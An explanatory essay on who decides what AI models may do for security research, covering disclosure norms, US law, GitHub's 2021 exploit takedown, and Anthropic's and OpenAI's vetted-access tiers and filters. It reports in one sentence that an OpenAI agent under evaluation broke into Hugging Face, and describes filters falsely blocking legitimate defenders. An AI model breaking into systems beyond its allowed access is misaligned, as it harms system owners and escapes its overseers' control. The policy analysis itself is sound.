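# Should private companies decide what counts as safe in security research?

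## Security research and who set its limits before AI

Security researchers find, test and explain weaknesses in software and computer systems, including by attacking them with permission. Some work for the company whose product they test, some for firms that companies hire, and others at universities or independently. Many now use AI models. The makers of the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, decide which security tasks those models will perform and who may use them for riskier work. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about whether private firms should hold that power.

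Much of the disagreement predates AI models. System owners, prosecutors and code-hosting sites had long set limits on security researchers, who often objected loudly.

### What researchers do

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers write exploits mostly to show that a flaw is real, because a software maker can dispute a description more easily than a short program that breaks in. Researchers call this kind of demonstration a proof of concept.

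Security research also includes penetration testing, in which a system's owner hires people to attack it within agreed limits. Malware analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they do and how to detect them. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product usually reports it privately, waits for the maker to release a fix (a patch), and only then publishes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is the norm. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a 2016 US government survey in which 92 percent of researchers reported using some form of it.

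One of the simplest security flaws lets a customer of an online shop see other customers' invoices. The shop shows each invoice at a web address that ends in a number. A logged-in customer viewing invoice 5001 changes the last digit to a 2 and sees a stranger's invoice, including their name and home address. The server checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them.

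A researcher can find this flaw by changing an invoice number and checking whether another customer's invoice appears. Proving it takes a few lines of code that log in as one customer and request another's invoice. After adding the missing check, a developer runs the same code again to make sure it now fails. A thief can also use the same code, running it in a loop to collect every invoice in the shop.

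Suppose someone asks for help with a script that logs in to a given account and requests invoices 5001 to 5100. The request could come from the shop's own developer, a tester the shop has hired, or the thief. The difference is whether the shop agreed and what happens to the invoices afterwards, and neither fact is in the request. The person can add "I have permission", but so can the thief. Some requests are clearly criminal, such as a plan to lock a hospital's files with a ransom note to go with it, but ordinary testing work looks much more like the invoice script.

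Security work is usually called dual-use when it is useful for both defence and attack and nothing in the task itself shows which is intended. The US standards agency NIST acknowledged in its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models that even the active probing of systems may be hard to classify as research or attack "without additional context". The researchers' advocacy group disclose.io highlights this passage in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

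Security professionals have argued for years about whether to publish attack tools. Both they and criminals use Metasploit, a free toolkit for exploiting known flaws. Patrick Fussell, who runs attack simulation at IBM, recalls in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows machines, became a standard tool in state hacking operations almost as soon as it came out. Fussell still thinks that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he doubts that this will last. People once needed skill and practice to use a published technique, which gave defenders time to respond, but AI models are shortening that time.

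### Owners and the terms of permission

If a request does not show whether it comes from a tester or a thief, the most direct way to tell them apart is to check whether the owner gave permission. Many owners give everyone permission in advance through a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists what people may test, which methods they may use, and where to send reports. Some also offer a bug bounty, a payment for reported flaws.

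Five government agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom set out what such a policy should contain in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. They want system owners to open as much as possible to testing because attackers ignore arbitrary boundaries. But they want researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. They list acts that an owner may forbid, including planting malware, copying or deleting data, guessing passwords by brute force, knocking a service offline and tricking staff. Under rules like these, the researcher in the shop could open one invoice to confirm the flaw, then stop and write the report.

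In return, the owner promises to treat research that follows the policy as authorised and not to sue over it. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* has required US federal agencies to publish disclosure policies since 2020. In it, CISA admitted that many researchers saw the government as defensive or litigious.

The arrangement's weakness is that an owner may be a poor judge of research that embarrasses it. In 2020 researchers at MIT found flaws in Voatz, a mobile voting app used in several US elections. Simpson writes that the company denied the findings and withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers, and that some of those involved say it reported one of the researchers to the FBI. HackerOne, which connects researchers with companies, then dropped Voatz from its platform. So an owner could change the rules after the research was done,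 though doing so did some harm to its reputation.

### The law and good faith

Criminal law also restricts research done without the owner's permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. The core offence does not require a bad motive, so a customer who opens a stranger's invoice to warn the shop of a security flaw could still be breaking the law.

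The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) summarises the ruling as holding that people who are entitled to see data do not break this law by looking at it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps an employee who snoops in a database at work, but not the customer in the shop, who was never entitled to see invoice 5002.

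A May 2022 policy might help the customer. In it, the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The department's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual for prosecutors that covers the Act, defines such research. The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that class of systems, or the people who use them, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not meet this definition, even if they call the work research.

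Intent matters under American law, but prosecutors judge it after the fact, from evidence of what the person did, wrote and said, and where the data went. They must also consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges.

The policy offers limited protection because it only instructs prosecutors. It gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it does not stop companies from suing. For *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The legal risk the researchers raised most often was contract law, since terms of service often forbid outsiders to study a product, followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some had abandoned projects. Others had found flaws and kept quiet about them, and one said a stranger had offered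 a life-changing sum for such undisclosed flaws, but the researcher did not sell them.

Interviews like these are good evidence that the fear is real and changes what people do, but they cannot show how common it is. In the 2016 survey, 60 percent of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker on disclosure. That was six years before the new policy, so the figure may have changed.

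Other governments have tried to write firmer protection. Portugal has put protection for researchers into statute, with conditions that include deleting any data within ten days of the fix, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Latvia published a draft in July 2026 that leaves intent out of the operative rule. It would protect a researcher whose actions were necessary to find and report a flaw and did not burden or endanger the system. disclose.io objected in its newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) that a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed. That seems right, and the risk comes with a rule that does not require anyone to guess at motives. Governments also had less precise tools, such as export controls on encryption and intrusion software.

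### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In practice, the sites that host code, not owners or prosecutors, decided much of what researchers could publish and read. The best-known dispute concerns GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share their work.

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software, to break into customers' systems. Microsoft issued patches, but a week later an estimated 125,000 servers still lacked them, and at least ten advanced hacking groups had used the flaws to attack Exchange servers, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*.

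On 10 March an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws, one of which let an attacker skip the login and act as an administrator. The Register's *Microsoft’s GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* put the Python file at 169 lines. The code did not work as posted, but three researchers told the news site The Record that it worked after some adjustment. GitHub took it down within hours. A spokesperson told Vice that GitHub recognised the educational value of exploit code, but that this code was for a recently disclosed vulnerability that attackers were actively using.

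Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, was "completely speechless" that Microsoft would remove a researcher's exploit code for its own product when a patch already existed. Others accused GitHub of a double standard because it had left up similar code for other companies' software. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, which regularly publishes exploits soon after a patch appears, accepted that nobody can share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits were worth it. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that a public exploit can be the push organisations need to install a patch. Tenable complained in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code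 while attackers were already inside servers worldwide.

Many people disagreed. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, answered Kennedy that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and that releasing a full attack that week was reckless. Malwarebytes (2021) also had some sympathy with Microsoft, because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Jang himself told Vice that the removal was "ok".

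Hutchins had the better argument about timing. It is less clear what the removal achieved, because copies of the file stayed up on archive sites and another security firm, Praetorian, published its own method for turning the flaws into an attack. The charge of a double standard never got a proper answer. Hutchins remembered GitHub removing code aimed at other companies' products and doubted that Microsoft was involved, but Microsoft declined to comment and GitHub did not reply to questions.

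On 29 April 2021, GitHub's security chief, Mike Hanley, published a draft revision of its rules and invited comments until 1 June. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021) explained that GitHub would ban "actively harmful content" but would welcome "at-rest code" in support of research. SecurityWeek reported that researchers disliked the draft.

The final version, which GitHub announced on 4 June, conceded a lot to them. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub acknowledged that its earlier wording was broad enough to seem hostile to dual-use projects. It now explicitly permitted such projects and said it would assume "positive intention". It banned direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defined as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of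 service or loss of data. The policy also included a right of appeal.

As of July 2026, GitHub's policy allowed it to restrict dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack was using GitHub itself to deliver the exploit. Even then, it would usually put the code behind a login and remove it only as a last resort. On a plain reading of the policy, the reason GitHub gave in March 2021, that attackers were exploiting the flaw somewhere, would no longer be enough on its own.

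Under the new rules, Microsoft still owns both the platform and much of the software that researchers test. In May 2026 a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for several unpatched Windows flaws, after what the researcher described as a failed attempt to report them. Microsoft disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft (2026) called such releases "never justifiable" and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, which many researchers took as a threat. Days later it said that it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who publish research, as The Stack reported. Microsoft had a stronger case than in 2021, because its customers had no patch to install and attackers later used some of the exploits. Even so, it had lost researchers' goodwill. Another researcher, Ammar Askar, soon published a working exploit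 for Microsoft's code editor on about an hour's notice and blamed the company's handling of earlier reports, according to The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process*.

### Refusal at the moment of use

None of these parties could stop anyone from writing an exploit. An owner could withhold permission, a prosecutor could bring charges later, and GitHub could take down a finished file that other people had already read and copied. Metasploit's developers cannot control a copy running on someone's laptop.

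The maker of an AI model receives the request privately, before the exploit exists, and can refuse based on its own judgment of what the person intends. Because the model is a general tool, the refusal may also deny a defender help with the fix. It also leaves outsiders very little to judge, whereas Kennedy and Hutchins could argue over the same 169 lines.

So far, the law holds the user responsible for the conduct that the company is judging. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity. According to *Policy Pulse*, the court reasoned that when a person directs an AI agent to a website, the person is the one accessing it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the agent is only a tool. The ruling was preliminary and did not resolve Amazon's contract and tort claims.

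Companies refuse partly through filters, automated classifiers that block or reroute requests or answers they flag as risky. A filter has little more than the text to go on, so it will sometimes block a hired tester as if they were a thief (a false block). Vetted access is meant to fix this by giving users the company has checked and approved fewer blocks or a more capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI each run such schemes under their own rules. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" in how it sets the terms of access and disclosure.

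People whom the companies turn away can use an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the maker's permission because its parameters are public. Some established organisations have already had to do this. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The staff who investigated first tried commercial models, but disclose.io reports that the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they did the forensic analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

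## How Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may do what

In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers. A security team that had installed the patch might want a working exploit to check that the attack now failed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what happened when users with different levels of access asked for one.

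An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 either saw a notice that the chat was "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" or got a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a script that looks for unpatched versions. For a user with vetted access, the model provided a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for a smaller group, wrote the attack for the live site and tested it on a local server.

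As with the invoice script, the request did not show whether the owner had agreed, so the answer depended on how much OpenAI already trusted the account.

### Usage policies, training and filters

Both companies hold every customer to a usage policy, including customers with vetted access. OpenAI forbids customers from using its services to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. Dual-use work breaks this rule if the user intends harm, lacks authorisation or exceeds it.

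Anthropic sorts requests by type of task. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which set out its rules before October 2026, divided the tasks that its filters block into two groups:

- Prohibited uses are "almost always used maliciously" and have little or no defensive value. Anthropic's examples were writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Vetted access did not unlock them.
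- High-risk dual-use work has real defensive uses. It includes exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools. Anthropic blocked it by default, but users could apply to have the block lifted.

The script that fetches a shop's invoices would probably count as dual-use if it fetched three invoices and as prohibited if it fetched three million. Anthropic did not publish a cutoff between the two.

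Anthropic's current rules, the *Cyber Verification Program*, are dated 6 October 2026, but Anthropic has since revised them to include a newer model. They prohibit everyone, however well vetted, from mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request with "stated malicious intent", which will catch only attackers who admit their intent.

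A request can fail because the model's maker trained it to decline or because a filter intervenes. OpenAI's filters can block a request, slow it down or reroute it to another model. In early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the filters rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work, to the weaker GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining the vetted access scheme. OpenAI planned to move from judging whole accounts to judging single requests in most cases.

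Anthropic has used the same method. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that at its public release in June 2026, Fable 5 passed some high-risk security questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Rerouting is less restrictive than a block because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Turning off a model's filters does not undo its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested the company's models on a private set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its filters on and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two access tiers, which removed the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and kept for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent.

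OpenAI chose these requests because they were advanced, so the results don't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But Blue made almost no difference for writing exploits. One published request was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which a thief could use to take over someone's accounts. The request included no reason and no mention of permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue.

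### Anthropic's three tiers

A researcher blocked by Anthropic's filter may see a link to an application form. One such notice, reproduced in Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, also suggested switching to an older model. Helton applied and a few days later received approval for dual-use work, though not for things like ransomware.

At that time the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three.

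| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
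| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security work. The public can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A higher tier therefore allows more kinds of security work but doesn't provide a more capable model. The filters for other fields, such as biology, stay on.

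The requirements for Defense Access are fairly light. Individuals show a government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest to basic security, such as logins that need more than a password. From 15 December 2026, those logins must also resist phishing, and long-lived access keys are no longer allowed.

Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's in-house attack team must name its leader and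 document the company's security programme.

In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic does not require them to submit each approval. It vets testers once and then mostly relies on them to get permission.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and must specify which of their tasks the Red Team tier still blocks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most operators to Defense Access.

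Approval covers work on the member's own systems, plus independent bug bounty research. Work for clients needs a separate approval.

Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review what the automated monitors flag. For Mythos models, it keeps data for 30 days. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can retain that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system that will store the data on the customer's infrastructure and still run automated checks on it.

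Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access without that condition, so the new wording is a small gain for members. Anthropic alone still decides whether a breach occurred. Before October, it also offered a form for appealing refusals and mistaken blocks. The current rules mention only that rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

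That earlier October version also told applicants why Anthropic might turn an organisation down. It gave five grounds:

- The organisation's main business is not defence.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- The organisation operates somewhere with legal or regulatory problems, where the capabilities might leak to others, or where someone could compel it to hand over access.
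- It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic did not rule these organisations out, but said it was more cautious with them.
- It does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for, which rise with each level.

Anthropic has since dropped this list. It may well still apply the same grounds, but applicants who read only the current rules would not learn that having police forces as customers could count against them.

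### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's tiers differ in which models they open as well as in what those models will do. As of 30 November 2026 the rules were these:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals only if the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
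| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Same safeguards as for the public | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI says Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, and Red is for advanced security assessments and "controlled vulnerability research". Individuals can apply only for Blue. A few have Red as an exception, but OpenAI does not explain how they got it.

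The table shows that both companies limit what independent researchers can do. On OpenAI's newest general models, Blue gives them no more than the public gets. Anthropic's limit is milder because Defense Access lets them use its newest model with fewer blocks, though not to develop exploits.

OpenAI evaluates applicants on identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", intended use, and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It may also ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work. It has not published a list of acceptable proofs, as Anthropic has, or a scale for weighing these factors. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

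For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must also approve the organisation for that model by name and check its security setup, and API requests must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI has not published separate criteria for choosing these organisations.

After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects. OpenAI monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September, individuals have also had to log in with a physical security key. Approval does not exempt users from data retention.

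In August 2026, OpenAI said that applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and that support staff could not override the result or explain it in detail. That month it also removed Blue access from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### How the schemes grew

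OpenAI opened its scheme to the public from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask for access for a whole team, and a smaller group could get more permissive models by invitation.

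In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations a preview of its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later described the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, including energy, water and healthcare providers. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

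Within days of the Mythos launch, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the programmer Willison (2026) called "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", though he found the announcement hard to follow. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It said OpenAI wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access and to rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. The review factors OpenAI now publishes are much less objective, because someone at the company has to judge how much an applicant would strengthen the ecosystem.

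By May OpenAI had three levels: standard GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. On 10 August OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers, offering both to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November it had stopped accepting applications for Red from individuals.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was expanding access. In June it released Fable 5, a filtered version of its strongest model, to the public. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and see the findings, but not prompt the model, on the theory that direct access carries most of the risk. With the October tiers, it opened Mythos to anyone who could pass the checks. Glasswing members were to move into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models.

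OpenAI and Anthropic have partly swapped positions on individual researchers. OpenAI now excludes them from its most permissive models, while Anthropic, which began by inviting organisations, now takes applications from them.

Google runs a narrower scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, infrastructure operators and large technology platforms early access to a security model. Flynn (2026) announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, and it had more than 650 partners at launch. The program permits dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering and malware analysis for defensive and academic purposes (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Google checks each organisation's background, including its "record of ethical operations", and takes applications through its cloud sales teams.

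Microsoft offers its security model only through a scanning system. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* describes the model as "available only to verified defenders" who sign up for that system. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have announced a comparable scheme.

### Four applicants

The published rules settle some cases easily. In the four hypothetical cases below, an important part of the answer depends on the company's judgement.

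Some bug hunters find flaws in their spare time and report them privately, so they have no CVE credit or bug bounty profile to show.

Anthropic's Defense Access explicitly covers bug bounty hunters and does not require applicants to have a track record. A passport and a sensible description of the work may be enough, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It does not say how it treats a description that it cannot check.

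Defense Access covers the "validation" of vulnerabilities and Red Team Access covers exploit development, but bug hunters often validate a flaw by writing a small exploit. Anthropic has not published where validation ends and exploit development begins. For the invoice flaw, a few lines of code that fetch one stranger's invoice look like validation. A program that takes over a phone through a browser flaw looks more like exploit development, even if the bug hunter wrote it to validate the flaw.

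This person could set up a company to get around the ban on individuals. But a small firm without other proof needs either two certified testers or a recent CVE credit in its own name, and they don't have such a credit yet.

OpenAI would consider an applicant for Blue if they are at least 18 and buy a security key. Its review also takes into account the applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem, and it is unclear how someone without a public record would demonstrate that. Blue access would help on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

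**A hospital security team** is the easiest case of the four. It investigates suspicious logins, analyses malware and checks that patches work, all of which fits Defense Access and Blue. The team probably has the paperwork, and Google names healthcare providers among the organisations it wants in Fairwind.

Even a quick two-day review could still be too slow during a ransomware attack, so a hospital would do well to apply before it needs the help. OpenAI does not promise a decision by any particular date. Data retention is another difficulty, because a hospital's server records can contain patient details, and Anthropic will store them unless the hospital has an exemption.

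To test its own network by attacking it, the hospital needs Red Team Access and an in-house team that meets the conditions. If it hires an outside testing firm, Anthropic wants that firm to apply. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for high-risk tests of critical systems, such as aircraft software, power grids and interbank transfers. An infusion pump that stops during a test could kill a patient, but the hospital cannot tell from these examples which tier it would need to test one.

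With Blue alone, the team would still face OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on the newest models. The hospital could ask for Red, but OpenAI does not publish what evidence would persuade it.

**A university laboratory abroad.** Suppose the laboratory is outside the United States and studies how attackers exploit phones, in order to publish defences.

Anthropic accepts universities as organisations, so Defense Access is open to the laboratory in principle. But the laboratory's research requires developing exploits, and Red Team Access is for testing firms and in-house teams "whose core work is offensive". Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house teams, testing firms and government teams, but lists none for academic researchers. The laboratory might apply as an in-house team and offer its papers as proof of skill. It would then have to confirm that someone with authority over each system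 approves the tests, which is awkward if it is testing a shop-bought phone without the maker's knowledge.

A laboratory's country may matter more than its research. Under the grounds it published in October, Anthropic would consider whether local law could force the laboratory to hand over its access, but it did not name any countries. A laboratory in Canada would presumably worry less about this than one in China, but neither could work out Anthropic's answer in advance.

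OpenAI does not list nationality among its review factors, though "risk considerations" is broad enough to include it. Red covers controlled vulnerability research, which fits the laboratory's work well. Its users must own the systems they test or analyse, or have explicit authorisation to do so. The laboratory owns the phone, but the phone's software licence may forbid reverse engineering, and OpenAI does not say whether owning the phone is enough.

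A firm finds flaws in phones, keeps them secret and sells police forces exploits for getting into suspects' devices. The police may have warrants, but the phones' owners have not agreed to the access.

Anthropic would probably turn down a firm that sells exploits to the police. Two of the October grounds for caution apply, because the firm's main business is not defence and it primarily serves law enforcement. It would also need separate approval to sell exploits, since that counts as work for customers. But Anthropic promised only to be cautious about such firms, and did not define "primarily". A firm that earns a third of its income from police and the rest from testing banks could plausibly get Red Team Access for its own systems. Anthropic would then have to notice if the bank testers' exploits ended up with the police. Anthropic accepts government attack teams, so a police force that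 wants to test its own network has a clear way to apply.

OpenAI's rules do not mention police customers. Daybreak is for defensive work, and members may not extend it to outside customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate arrangement for security firms that protect their clients, but breaking into a suspect's phone is hard to present as defence. The best argument for a firm that does this for the police would be that a court had authorised it. OpenAI forbids dual-use work "without proper authorization", and its Daybreak rules do not specify whether a warrant can replace the owner's consent.

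## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

Anthropic or OpenAI ultimately decides on each of those four applicants. Someone can defend this arrangement on the grounds that the developer is currently better placed than anyone else to decide, without thinking that private companies should hold this power forever. There are several reasons to think the developer is better placed, some much stronger than others.

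### What the developer knows and can do

The developer is the first to learn what a new model can do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. At first, only Anthropic knew that someone had to decide whether to release the model in the usual way.

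Outsiders had some warning. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In testimony to Congress titled *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the new models' abilities followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone. But a government cannot tell from a trend which model will cross a dangerous line, or in which week.

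The developer can also keep control after release, as long as the model stays on its own servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the general argument for this approach, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. People use the model through an interface but never get a copy, and the developer sets rules on who may use it and for what. Shevlane argues that when know-how is published, readers learn either too little to do anything useful or enough to do harm as well. An interface allows finer distinctions, because the developer can watch how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

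Once people had copied the Exchange exploit from GitHub in 2021, GitHub could no longer track or stop its use. By contrast, a thief who uses a hosted model to collect a shop's invoices leaves a record with the model's developer, which can close the account as soon as it notices. This advantage is mostly a reason for the developer to enforce the rules, which someone else could still write. Shevlane compares this to alcohol sales, where shops turn away underage customers but governments set the legal age.

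A private company is also generally free to choose its customers, within the limits of discrimination and competition law. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for example, screen orders because someone could use a sequence to build a biological weapon. If people will blame a company for what a customer does with its product, it seems fair to let the company turn that customer away.

It is unclear how much legal blame developers would bear. The Perplexity ruling treated the AI agent as the user's tool, which hardly suggests that developers will be held liable for every break-in. Damage to their reputation is more certain. The freedom to refuse is also a weaker argument when the product is harder to do without. A hospital that needs a model to keep up with its attackers is worse off when refused than a customer turned away by a shop.

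Finally, nobody else may be ready to decide. A panel of the US National Academies found that AI capability was advancing faster than the mechanisms needed to keep systems secure. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that by April 2026 the company had briefed senior US officials on the model, Mythos, and offered to help the government evaluate it. It was not clear that the government had accepted. The government was also trying to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. No agency was prepared to choose who got Mythos if Anthropic declined to.

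This is probably the most persuasive argument for that month, and the one that will weaken most over time, because governments can hire testers and write rules. Anthropic already reviews applications for its highest tier with US officials.

### Giving defenders a head start

The companies' schemes follow an idea called differential access, which means giving a capability to defenders before attackers get it, to widen the gap between them. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped to coin the term in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Under the original proposal, developers would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, even by publishing the model. They would manage access to medium-risk ones by checking users and favouring defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. They would deny the most dangerous capabilities to everyone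 except a few defenders, who would get access because attackers might steal or build a similar model.

One proposed scheme was a small coalition of AI developers and major software organisations that would find and fix flaws in their own code. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had in mind as members, all became Glasswing partners.

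Who gets a model first matters because fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker needs only one working exploit, but the software's maker has to write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything, and then every customer has to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world, as a reminder of why people test updates first. Suppose a model can find the invoice flaw in an afternoon and the shop needs a week to fix it. If the shop and the thief get the model on the same day, the thief has most of a week to collect invoices. If the shop gets it a month earlier, it can fix the flaw before the thief has the model.

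Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as earlier security tools did. Their example is fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could gain more during the transition "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

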